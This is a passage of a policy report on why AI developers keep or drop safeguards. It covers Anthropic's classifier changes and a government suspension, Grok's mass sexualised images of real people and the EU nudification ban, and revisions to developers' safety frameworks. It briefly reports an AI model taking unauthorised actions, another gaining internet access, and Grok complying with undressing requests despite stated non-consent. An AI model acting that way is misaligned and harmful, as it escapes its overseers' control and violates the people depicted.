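The change to the biology classifier gives a rough idea of how many harmless questions the original version had caught. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the company had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. If the new version blocks only questions that the old one also blocked, about 85 of every 100 biology questions that Fable had passed to Opus are ones Anthropic now considers safe for Fable to answer. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to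 Opus, the weaker model.

Some of this narrowing is better engineering, since a more accurate classifier can block fewer harmless requests without letting more dangerous ones through. Other changes reduced protection. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though still not to write code that exploits them. Commercial pressure also removed a protection for some customers before its replacement existed. After consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic designed a system that keeps customers' data on storage they control. But according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, eligible customers could use the model with no data retention until that system was ready.

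Anthropic tightened its measures against distillation over the same period. It argues that copied models may lack safeguards, which is a real danger to outsiders. But distillation also helps competitors, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to prevent it, and that reason does not apply to biological weapons.

Anthropic has started to vet some users as well as check their requests. Biologists and security researchers can apply to use Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions on their kind of work. Safeguards then obstruct legitimate users less but still apply to people Anthropic hasn't vetted, although a small laboratory may find it harder to get approval than a large drug company.

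### Access to the market as an incentive

Users evidently wanted weaker safeguards, and some would probably have paid more for them. In the inequality from the start of the report, the safeguards' direct benefit to buyers, *b*, was close to zero or negative, and their cost, *c*, included the loss of every programmer who gave up on the model. A company that considered only those two terms would have removed the safeguards.

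Anthropic had another reason to keep the safeguards. It had said in April that it would not offer a model this capable to everyone until its safeguards were strong enough, so by its own rule it could sell Fable to the public only with strict classifiers. The safeguards therefore helped Anthropic earn money even from customers who disliked them.

The order of 12 June showed that the government could also stop a model's sales. A fine takes part of a company's revenue, but a suspension takes all the revenue from the model until it is lifted. This can give developers a strong incentive to adopt safeguards. Suppose that strict safeguards cost a developer 2% of a model's sales. A 19-day shutdown costs about 5% of a year's sales, so the safeguards pay for themselves only if they make a shutdown that year nearly 40 percentage points less likely. If a better model will replace this one after three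 months, 19 days is 21% of its time on sale, and a reduction of about 10 points is enough. If the risk is a permanent ban at launch, a reduction of 2 points is enough.

The incentive is therefore stronger in AI than for a product that sells for ten years. It can also outlast the order. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing industry analyst, told Fortune (2026) during the shutdown that he expected the two sides to make up within 48 hours and clash again six weeks later. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the government could take similar action in future (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

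It is harder to say how much of Fable's caution came from fear of the government. In the month before launch, Anthropic had already doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It was talking to officials throughout that month and may have been trying to avoid an intervention, but its managers could equally have been worried about a disaster. Only the new classifier of 1 July clearly resulted from the order. Within a few months, the cybersecurity safeguards as a whole were interrupting users much less often.

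### Good safeguards or good relations

Rivals also had to deal with the government. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). It released the model more widely in July. Sam Altman called the process very productive and said on CNBC that "you really want to be confident in your safety claims", because otherwise the world would quickly become uncomfortable. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* concluded that AI companies now need to keep the government happy.

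Altman's remark and Axios' conclusion describe different incentives. A company that needs well-founded safety claims will spend money on testing and better classifiers, while one that needs officials' goodwill may spend it on meetings in Washington. The threat of a shutdown improves safeguards only if better safeguards make a shutdown less likely, and the Fable order gave companies little reason to think they would.

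The government did not explain the order in detail, and it had not agreed with industry on how serious a safeguard bypass must be to justify action. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a standard might have prevented the export controls. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government suspended a model whose safeguards its experts rated highly, then let it return with one bypass technique blocked and a list of promises about cooperation. A dispute with the Pentagon had already soured Anthropic's relations with the administration, and a competitor could reasonably have concluded that good relations mattered at least as much as a good classifier.

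Such an order can also discourage honest testing. Every safeguard in the industry has weaknesses, as Anthropic wrote when it launched the model. If one reported weakness can take a product off the market, developers have a reason to keep outside researchers away and to search for weaknesses in their rivals' products.

Anthropic instead invited security researchers to report further weaknesses, promised the government earlier access to its models for testing, and began setting up round-the-clock monitoring of the most important reports. The company has a commercial interest in calling the order a mistake, and the officials may have known things they could not put in a letter. The officials were also the only people in the dispute with the power to act for potential victims of a cyberattack, who had no contract with Anthropic or subscription to cancel.

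The objection therefore applies more to how the government used its power than to the power itself. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating techniques that bypass safeguards. The rating depends on how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If the government suspended models only when a technique scored above a published threshold, developers would have a reason to improve the safeguards themselves. But the companies drafting the scale also sell AI models, so officials would need enough expertise to do the scoring without them.

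## Grok's sexualised images of real people and the EU ban

Most of Fable's customers did not want to launch a cyberattack, so its safeguards bothered them only when the classifiers made mistakes. But when an image generator refuses to generate an undressed image of a stranger, it denies some users what they asked for in order to protect someone who is not a customer.

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, built into his social network, X. On 29 December 2025, it gained a feature that let X users edit photographs with a short instruction. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* gives "put her in a bikini" as an example and reports that Musk at first joined in by reposting bikini pictures of himself and Bill Gates. Other users asked Grok to strip women and children or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

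### Counting the images

The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, from which CCDH estimated a total of about 3 million. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the rate as 190 a minute.

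The two totals differ mainly because CCDH also counted men and children. Its figure for women was just under 2 million, close to the newspaper's. The sample was large enough that the sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point, so any serious error would come from how the researchers decided what was sexualised. Neither total measures how many of the people depicted had consented to the images.

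CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise. It is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could have shifted it by a fifth in either direction, and the researchers had to judge age from appearance. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, though 23,000 is the central estimate.

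These totals also show how popular the feature was when it was free. They don't show how many people would have paid for it, but xAI's first restriction, on 9 January, limited image editing on X to paying subscribers. In the earlier inequality, the benefit *b* of a safeguard against such images was negative, because the safeguard would have removed something popular that the company was briefly prepared to sell.

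### What xAI restricted, and when

X initially put the responsibility on users. At the start of January, its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Restrictions on the tool itself came later. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* covers those made in January, and The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) covers a subsequent one.

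| Date | Restriction | Pressure before it | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | Only paying users could edit images through Grok on X | Outcry from victims and regulators | Subscribers could still make the images |
| 14 January | Technical limits on editing pictures of real people on X | A British investigation, and temporary blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia | The separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people |
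| By October | Pornographic material blocked for under-18s and users who had not verified their age | Findings from the British investigation | Adults could still view it |

As part of the limits of 14 January, X said it would stop users generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such pictures were illegal. A company that thought the images were wrong, or bad for business, would have had little reason to block them only where they were illegal.

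The restrictions also did not fully work. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) cites Politico's finding that they did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant. Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users told it that the person had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images remained on the platform. This is weaker evidence about the safeguard than Reuters' test, because a company can stop making images without deleting old ones.

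### The laws that already applied

Britain and the EU both had relevant laws before the feature launched. Ofcom, the British media regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. It opened its investigation a few days before the January limits. Nine months later it was deciding whether X had broken the law, and the only clear result so far was the change to age checks.

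The European Commission also opened an investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In December, Vergnolle still described the case as a test of whether the Commission could enforce the Act at all. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* notes that the Act covers Grok as part of X, but not a stand-alone app made only to undress people in images.

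The penalty *F* was therefore large from the beginning, but it did not stop the launch. Either xAI's managers thought the probability *p* of a fine was low, or they did not consider it. Investigations, foreign blocks and public anger all came within about two weeks, so nobody outside the company can say which of them led xAI to impose the limits of 14 January. The speed of xAI's response suggests that an open investigation can influence a company long before any fine.

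### What the EU ban prohibits

Members of the European Parliament called for a ban in mid-January, and it applied from 2 December. The ban passed quickly because it could be added to a bill already under way, the Digital Omnibus, which amended the EU's AI Act mainly to simplify and postpone other duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. The Council, which represents national governments, and the Parliament each added one.

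The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for purposes such as police work and authorised safety testing.

How the ban applies depends on what a company does with the system:

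- A *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market, breaks the law if it intends the system to make such material. It also breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.
- A deployer breaks the law only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material. A design agency whose image tool produces a nude by accident has not broken it.

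The AI Act does not treat someone who uses a system for private purposes as a deployer. A teenager who uses an AI tool to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph is therefore mostly a matter for criminal law, while the ban applies to the company that supplied the tool.

The preamble to the law's official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Providers must also correct misuse once they observe it or someone reports it. The safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Because this standard depends on what good developers already do, a company that doesn't improve its safeguards could fall out of compliance as filters get better,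 even if the law stays the same.

The ban defines nudity narrowly. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and the preamble excludes partly nude pictures that reveal none of these. The ban therefore usually would not cover a picture of an adult produced by "put her in a bikini", the instruction that made Grok notorious. Many of the 3 million images in CCDH's estimate probably fall outside the ban for the same reason, though privacy or harassment laws may still apply to them.

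Without the exclusion, the ban might catch clothing shops that let customers try on swimwear virtually. But the exclusion also means a company could comply fully and still let strangers make pictures that humiliate people.

### Fines and the first days

Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. A 7% fine could be a serious deterrent for a large company. If an image tool without safeguards raised turnover by 1%, the expected fine would exceed a year's added turnover once the chance of receiving the maximum was above one in seven.

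Fines are a weaker deterrent for a small site that only makes fake nude images of people. For small and medium-sized firms, the AI Act caps fines at a fixed sum or 7% of turnover, whichever is lower. A site with €2 million in turnover would therefore risk at most €140,000, which it could treat as a cost of doing business. An order to withdraw the service would be a much greater threat, if an authority could enforce it.

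*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that national authorities will do most of the enforcing, but the Commission's AI Office will handle Grok. The Office has sole responsibility for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for systems built into very large platforms. Grok on X meets both conditions, and the separate Grok app meets the first. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

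NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban began. The finding comes from research for Green members of the European Parliament, who want stricter enforcement, but it is easy to check. The only site that seemed to have gone was subject to Estonian law. One case proves little, but it fits the expectation that an EU ban works best on companies within the EU's reach.

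Together the ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, a little over 6 million of them from the EU. An operator outside the EU could block EU visitors and keep about five sixths of its visits. It would lose even fewer by ignoring the ban unless someone objected.

### App stores, card companies and advertisers

The Commission's first formal step was to write to Apple, Google and Meta. It asked how nudification apps reach users through their platforms (Stanciuc, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026) and how the companies stop people, including children, from downloading illegal apps (Sky TG24, *Deepfake sessuali e AI*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, three American senators had questioned technology companies about nudification apps in app stores and digital advertisements (U.S. Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’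 Apps*, 2026).

These intermediaries can cut a seller off from its customers, though they are neither buyers nor governments. Like the order that suspended Fable, removal from an app store ends all revenue from that channel. It also requires no court case, and it works even when a regulator cannot find the company's owners.

Card companies have shown how quickly commercial pressure can work. Victims had been asking Pornhub to remove videos for years. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the site after a New York Times column described videos of child abuse and rape on it. Four days later, Pornhub took down every video from an unverified uploader, which was most of its library.

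But intermediaries have mixed motives. An app store takes a share of what apps earn, and an advertising company is paid to promote them, so each gives up income when it enforces its rules. The stores failed to keep these apps out, which led to the questions from Brussels and Washington. Intermediaries also have more reason to be lenient with a large partner, because removing X would anger Musk and millions of other people, while almost nobody would mind the removal of an obscure nudification app. App stores also have no control over websites, where the ten services in the Green research operate. Advertisers can pressure a social network, but each decides alone and may care only about what appears beside its own advertisements.

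This pressure is part of *r*, the costs of removal, in the inequality. How long it lasts depends partly on governments, because an app store that polices apps in response to the Commission's questions may become less strict once the Commission stops asking.

### Developers that blocked such images earlier

OpenAI had safeguards of this kind years before the ban, though no AI law required them. When it introduced its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, it prohibited sexual content, removed explicit pictures from the training data and did not let users upload photographs of realistic faces. It allowed edits to real faces that September, saying its filters had improved.

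OpenAI's motives for barring nude images from DALL·E 2 are hard to separate. It wanted to sell to businesses, and a scandal over such images could have driven away customers who had never used the image generator. Staff may also have found the images repugnant. Apple restricts sexual content in iPhone apps, but DALL·E 2 began as a website, so app store rules cannot explain the original decision. OpenAI later decided to allow erotic conversations with ChatGPT but not nude pictures of strangers, a distinction that either principle or concern for its reputation would explain.

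The same safeguard was worth more to OpenAI than to xAI because the two companies had different things to lose. Musk had promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals, and provocative pictures brought attention to a social network that depends on it. Competition allowed xAI to offer what other companies refused to, rather than forcing it to copy the safer product.

### Evidence that would settle the question

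User demand did not produce this safeguard, and the partial version that exists came after public anger and official action. The ban has applied for only a few days, so it is too early to know whether it will sustain a better one. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so the meaning of "adequate" could still become clearer.

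If enforcement works, European visits to nudification sites should fall from October's 6 million while visits elsewhere hold steady. A fall everywhere would suggest that card companies or search engines caused it, and no fall would mean that the sites' operators were right to think the risk was small.

Researchers could send Grok identical requests from inside the EU and from countries without a similar law, and repeat the test every few months. If Grok refused only in the EU, that would be good evidence that the law was responsible. Bikini edits would be a useful comparison because the ban does not cover most of them. If Grok kept refusing those in the EU after the publicity faded, some pressure other than the ban or the publicity would have to be keeping the safeguard in place.

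## Testing before release: a revoked order, revised promises and new rules

From late 2023, the US government required developers of the most powerful AI models to report how they had tested them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A new president ended the requirement in January 2025. Developers use the results of such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, though testing is not itself a safety feature.

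### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. According to the Federal Register (2023), companies had to report to the government their training plans, who held a model's parameters and how they protected those parameters from theft. They also had to submit the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and describe what they had done in response. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, the results had to cover biological weapons, software attacks, attempts to influence events and the possibility of a model copying itself.

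The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about 300 times as many as GPT-3 needed. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

This part of the order set no standard that a model had to pass. A developer could have reported that its model would help a novice make a pathogen, and the reporting duty would not have stopped the release. Complying therefore took little extra work for any company that already ran such tests.

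### What developers did after the revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reported that the duty to submit test results ended that day. Work on a permanent reporting rule, which the Commerce Department had proposed but not finished, ended too. The next month, Vice President J.D. Vance told an international summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* reported that the administration was about to make deep cuts at the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested models.

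The leading developers nevertheless went on testing, though not always as thoroughly or as promptly as they had promised.

| Developer | What it kept or added | What it dropped, delayed or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests for weapons and autonomy, and a promise to tell the government about models that needed stronger protection | Dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Its testing framework and safety reports for its main models | Released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025, and disputed what its framework required in February 2026 |
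| Google | Its testing framework and safety reports | Published the report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model's launch in March 2025 |
| xAI | A first draft framework in February 2025 and a fuller one in August | Exempted a coding model from its own limit a week later |

The government also kept some access to new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let a federal agency examine their major models before and after release. The AI Safety Institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was still evaluating some companies' models in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

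This is the closest AI has come to a direct test of durability after repeal, and it counts against the simplest form of the durability claim, because testing continued after the penalty *F* fell to zero. But the order had not created the practice. Leading developers promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models, and Anthropic published its testing policy a month before Biden signed the order. Developers made further promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and European rules were on the way. The order lasted less than 15 months, and its reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot compare what companies told the government before and after.

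One part of the arrangement did depend on the law, and it ended immediately. The order covered every developer above the threshold, willing or not, while the voluntary agreements covered only the companies that signed them. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements left out some leading developers and did not require anyone to publish the results.

### A voluntary version of the old rule

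The government returned to testing after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which CIO Dive called "a striking about-face". The order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine their most capable models before other trusted organisations receive them. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and industry leaders reportedly pressed for 14, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*.

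According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the order says it creates no mandatory licence or approval. A developer might still have hesitated to refuse a review, because the government suspended Fable 5 ten days after the order was signed. Less than a year and a half after the old rule was repealed in 2025, the order brought back a weaker version of it. The old rule had addressed a real danger, and that danger grew as models improved.

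### Anthropic's promise, before and after

Companies can also repeal their own rules, and with fewer formalities. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the first published framework of its kind, Anthropic originally promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, defined *capability thresholds*, such as the ability to significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. Anthropic tested new models against these thresholds. If it could not show that a model fell well short of one, it would treat the model as having crossed it and apply stricter safeguards. If those safeguards were not ready and no temporary measure was adequate, it would withdraw the model or pause training.

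Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed what followed from a bad result.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic assesses risk | After a large jump in a model's training, or six months of improvements | In a public Risk Report every three to six months, with updates for much more capable models |
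| What it does if safeguards fall short | Withdraws the model or pauses training | Explains whether the benefits justify the risk |
| When it promises to delay | Whenever it cannot meet its own standard | When it has a clear lead, or when all its close rivals have strong safeguards and it does not |
| What rivals' behaviour changes | A footnote let it lower its safeguards if a less careful rival posed a serious risk | It recommends the strictest safeguards to the whole industry but does not promise to adopt them alone |
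| Who checks from outside | A yearly review of whether it followed its procedures | The same, plus experts who review some Risk Reports |

(The promises to delay in version 3.0 cover only models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.)

This revision kept testing and reporting, and made the reports fuller. They now cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But the company no longer commits to stopping if a test result is bad.

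### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) defended the change mainly as a response to competition. If one careful developer paused while others continued, it argued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also found that its tests were rarely conclusive. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Yet passing did not show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that better models appeared before the trials ended. Finally, some of the planned safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable foreign intelligence services, were beyond any single company.

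Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote that the old policy also created "an enormous amount of pressure" on Anthropic to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting otherwise could force a ruinous delay. He did not think the company had given in to the pressure. Brittney Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and draws a harsher conclusion. She writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, and recalls that two critics predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

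Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who study AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they argue that the footnote about rivals had always made the promise conditional, and that an honest policy is better than one the company would abandon under pressure. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. But they fear that other developers will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

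Critics on the forum LessWrong had understood the promise differently. In the discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had never described it as depending on what other companies did. Both accounts are plausible, because the condition appeared only in a footnote. The misunderstanding helped Anthropic by giving it a reputation for a firmer promise than it had made.

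### OpenAI and the meaning of its own framework

OpenAI left its promise unchanged in February 2026, but critics accused it of breaking that promise. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Critics argued that, under the company's Preparedness Framework, this rating required safeguards against *misalignment*, in this case the danger that the model itself would act against its developer's intentions. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

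OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the question before the release.

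OpenAI may well have described its original intention accurately, but its interpretation means that uncertainty favours release when the safeguards depend on an ability the company cannot measure. By contrast, Anthropic's old policy treated a model as dangerous unless the company could clear it.

The xAI case left less room for interpretation because it involved a number. In August 2025 the company set a limit of 50% on how often a model could lie in a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit was not meant for coding models. A later general-purpose model scored 49%. The limit may have influenced xAI where the company accepted that it applied, though a score so close to the limit could also be luck.

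### Pauses without a promise

Companies seem to keep voluntary commitments while they cost little. Anthropic introduced its classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025 to comply with its own policy, found that it could afford them and kept them after the revision. It dropped the promise to pause before it ever had to pause. In these cases the embarrassment of breaking a promise (part of *r*) was too small to outweigh a large *c*. A company can also reduce the embarrassment by changing the policy first.

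But both OpenAI and Anthropic later paused work that year, Anthropic after giving up its promise. On 18 August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI also stopped training and testing its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes what the company changed. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, and it now reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release.

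Mills and Sabin (2026) reported on 1 September, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, that Anthropic had also paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory in January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

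Anthropic paused under a policy that no longer required it to, which suggests that the text of a promise is a poor guide to behaviour. Recent accidents are a more likely explanation for the pauses. The pauses also weaken the argument that competition makes any delay impossible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news, although investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the model was unusually powerful. However, the pauses were short, so they provide little evidence about whether a company would accept a year's delay.

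### California and New York turn promises into duties

Two states have given companies' safety frameworks some legal force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. California took its threshold of 10²⁶ calculations from Biden's order, so the threshold remains in state law even though the order was revoked.

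The direct penalty under SB 53 is small for a large company. Gallagher puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. But a company could now be taken to court for breaking the kind of promise that once drew complaints from bloggers. If the law changes how large companies behave, it will probably be through investigations and publicity.

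This gives companies a reason to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. Gallagher complains that the legal document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says it wants the voluntary policy to concentrate on the gravest risks instead of covering every legal obligation. Because the two documents are separate, Anthropic could revise its most important promises in February without changing the one that the law enforces.

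Dean Ball sees the flexibility of SB 53 as a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the right tests. That is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a weaker one for letting each company choose its own. The state laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and it proposed no federal testing requirement to replace them.

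### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

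The signatories have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Common minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, and board reviews are also due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

An outside auditor could have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by interpreting OpenAI's framework before the release. But auditors can only check whether a company follows existing rules, and Gallagher expects Anthropic's compliance framework to pass easily because it requires so little. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, also reports concern that some evaluators lack independence because they have close ties to the industry and share its funders.

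The Accord has no *F*, but the government has tied its prestige to it, which may make a public withdrawal more embarrassing than changing a company policy. The White House has considered making the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. For now the administration prefers cooperation to regulation, as Vice President Vance said on the day of the signing.

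### Why developers ask for regulation

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for regulation and for independent testing before release, although companies do not usually ask governments to restrict them. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic has already taken towards them.

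One explanation is that under a common rule, a careful developer no longer loses sales to less careful rivals. Suppose that extra testing costs a developer $50 million and delays its next model by a month. If its main rival skips the tests, the developer may also lose $300 million in sales to that rival. If a law delays both, customers cannot avoid the wait by switching, and most of the sales arrive a month late rather than being lost. The rule adds a penalty for skipping the tests and also makes *c* much smaller. A developer that wants to test more would then be better off with the law than without it.

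Developers are under real pressure to move quickly. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and developers need better models to justify that spending to shareholders. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no company could slow down alone. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals, made in its revised policy, also fits this explanation.

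The other explanation is that regulation keeps competitors out. If testing cost $50 million, Anthropic would earn that much in less than seven hours at its third-quarter rate, but a start-up that takes in $100 million a year would spend half its revenue. Rules that require monitoring or updates could also hurt large developers of open-weight models. Mills notes that the leading companies are trying to stop customers from moving to these cheaper models.

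Some critics also see political and publicity motives behind the requests. In the Associated Press article that ABC News carried, experts and former government evaluators said the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight as they prepared to sell shares. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms such as the military use of AI. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. Anthropic replied that it had asked for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

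The details of the rules that companies support are better evidence than their speeches. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, and the company endorsed SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Neither the policy nor the law would do much to keep start-ups out. But the industry's reported request for a 14-day federal review suggests that some companies want a common rule only if it is light. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic ought to lobby harder for regulation, since it argues that only regulation can solve the problem.

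A company can have both motives, and a rule that serves its interests may still protect the public. Much depends on who writes the standards. Gallagher suggests copying American financial auditing, in which a separate expert board writes companies' accounting rules under a federal regulator's oversight. Developers could advise such a board, but they could not rewrite a test that their next model was about to fail.

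## Seat belts, airbags and airline safety: a longer record

AI rules and promises are only a few years old, so they can't show what happens to a safety feature over decades. Cars have a much longer record. Since the 1950s, American carmakers have advertised safety and then stopped, Congress has ended one safety rule within months, and the Supreme Court has preserved another.

### Ford's 1956 safety package

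In September 1955 Ford introduced its 1956 models with what it called "Lifeguard" design. Every car had stronger door latches, a mirror less likely to scatter glass and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly in a crash. Buyers could add padding for $16, or padding and seat belts for $25. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it to promote safety.

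The campaign lasted about six months. Chevrolet, a General Motors (GM) brand, had a restyled car and was outselling Ford, whose car had hardly changed. In late January Ford's managers told their publicists to play down safety, and by March the advertisements were about styling and performance again. Many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell," according to the museum note accompanying The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* (1955).

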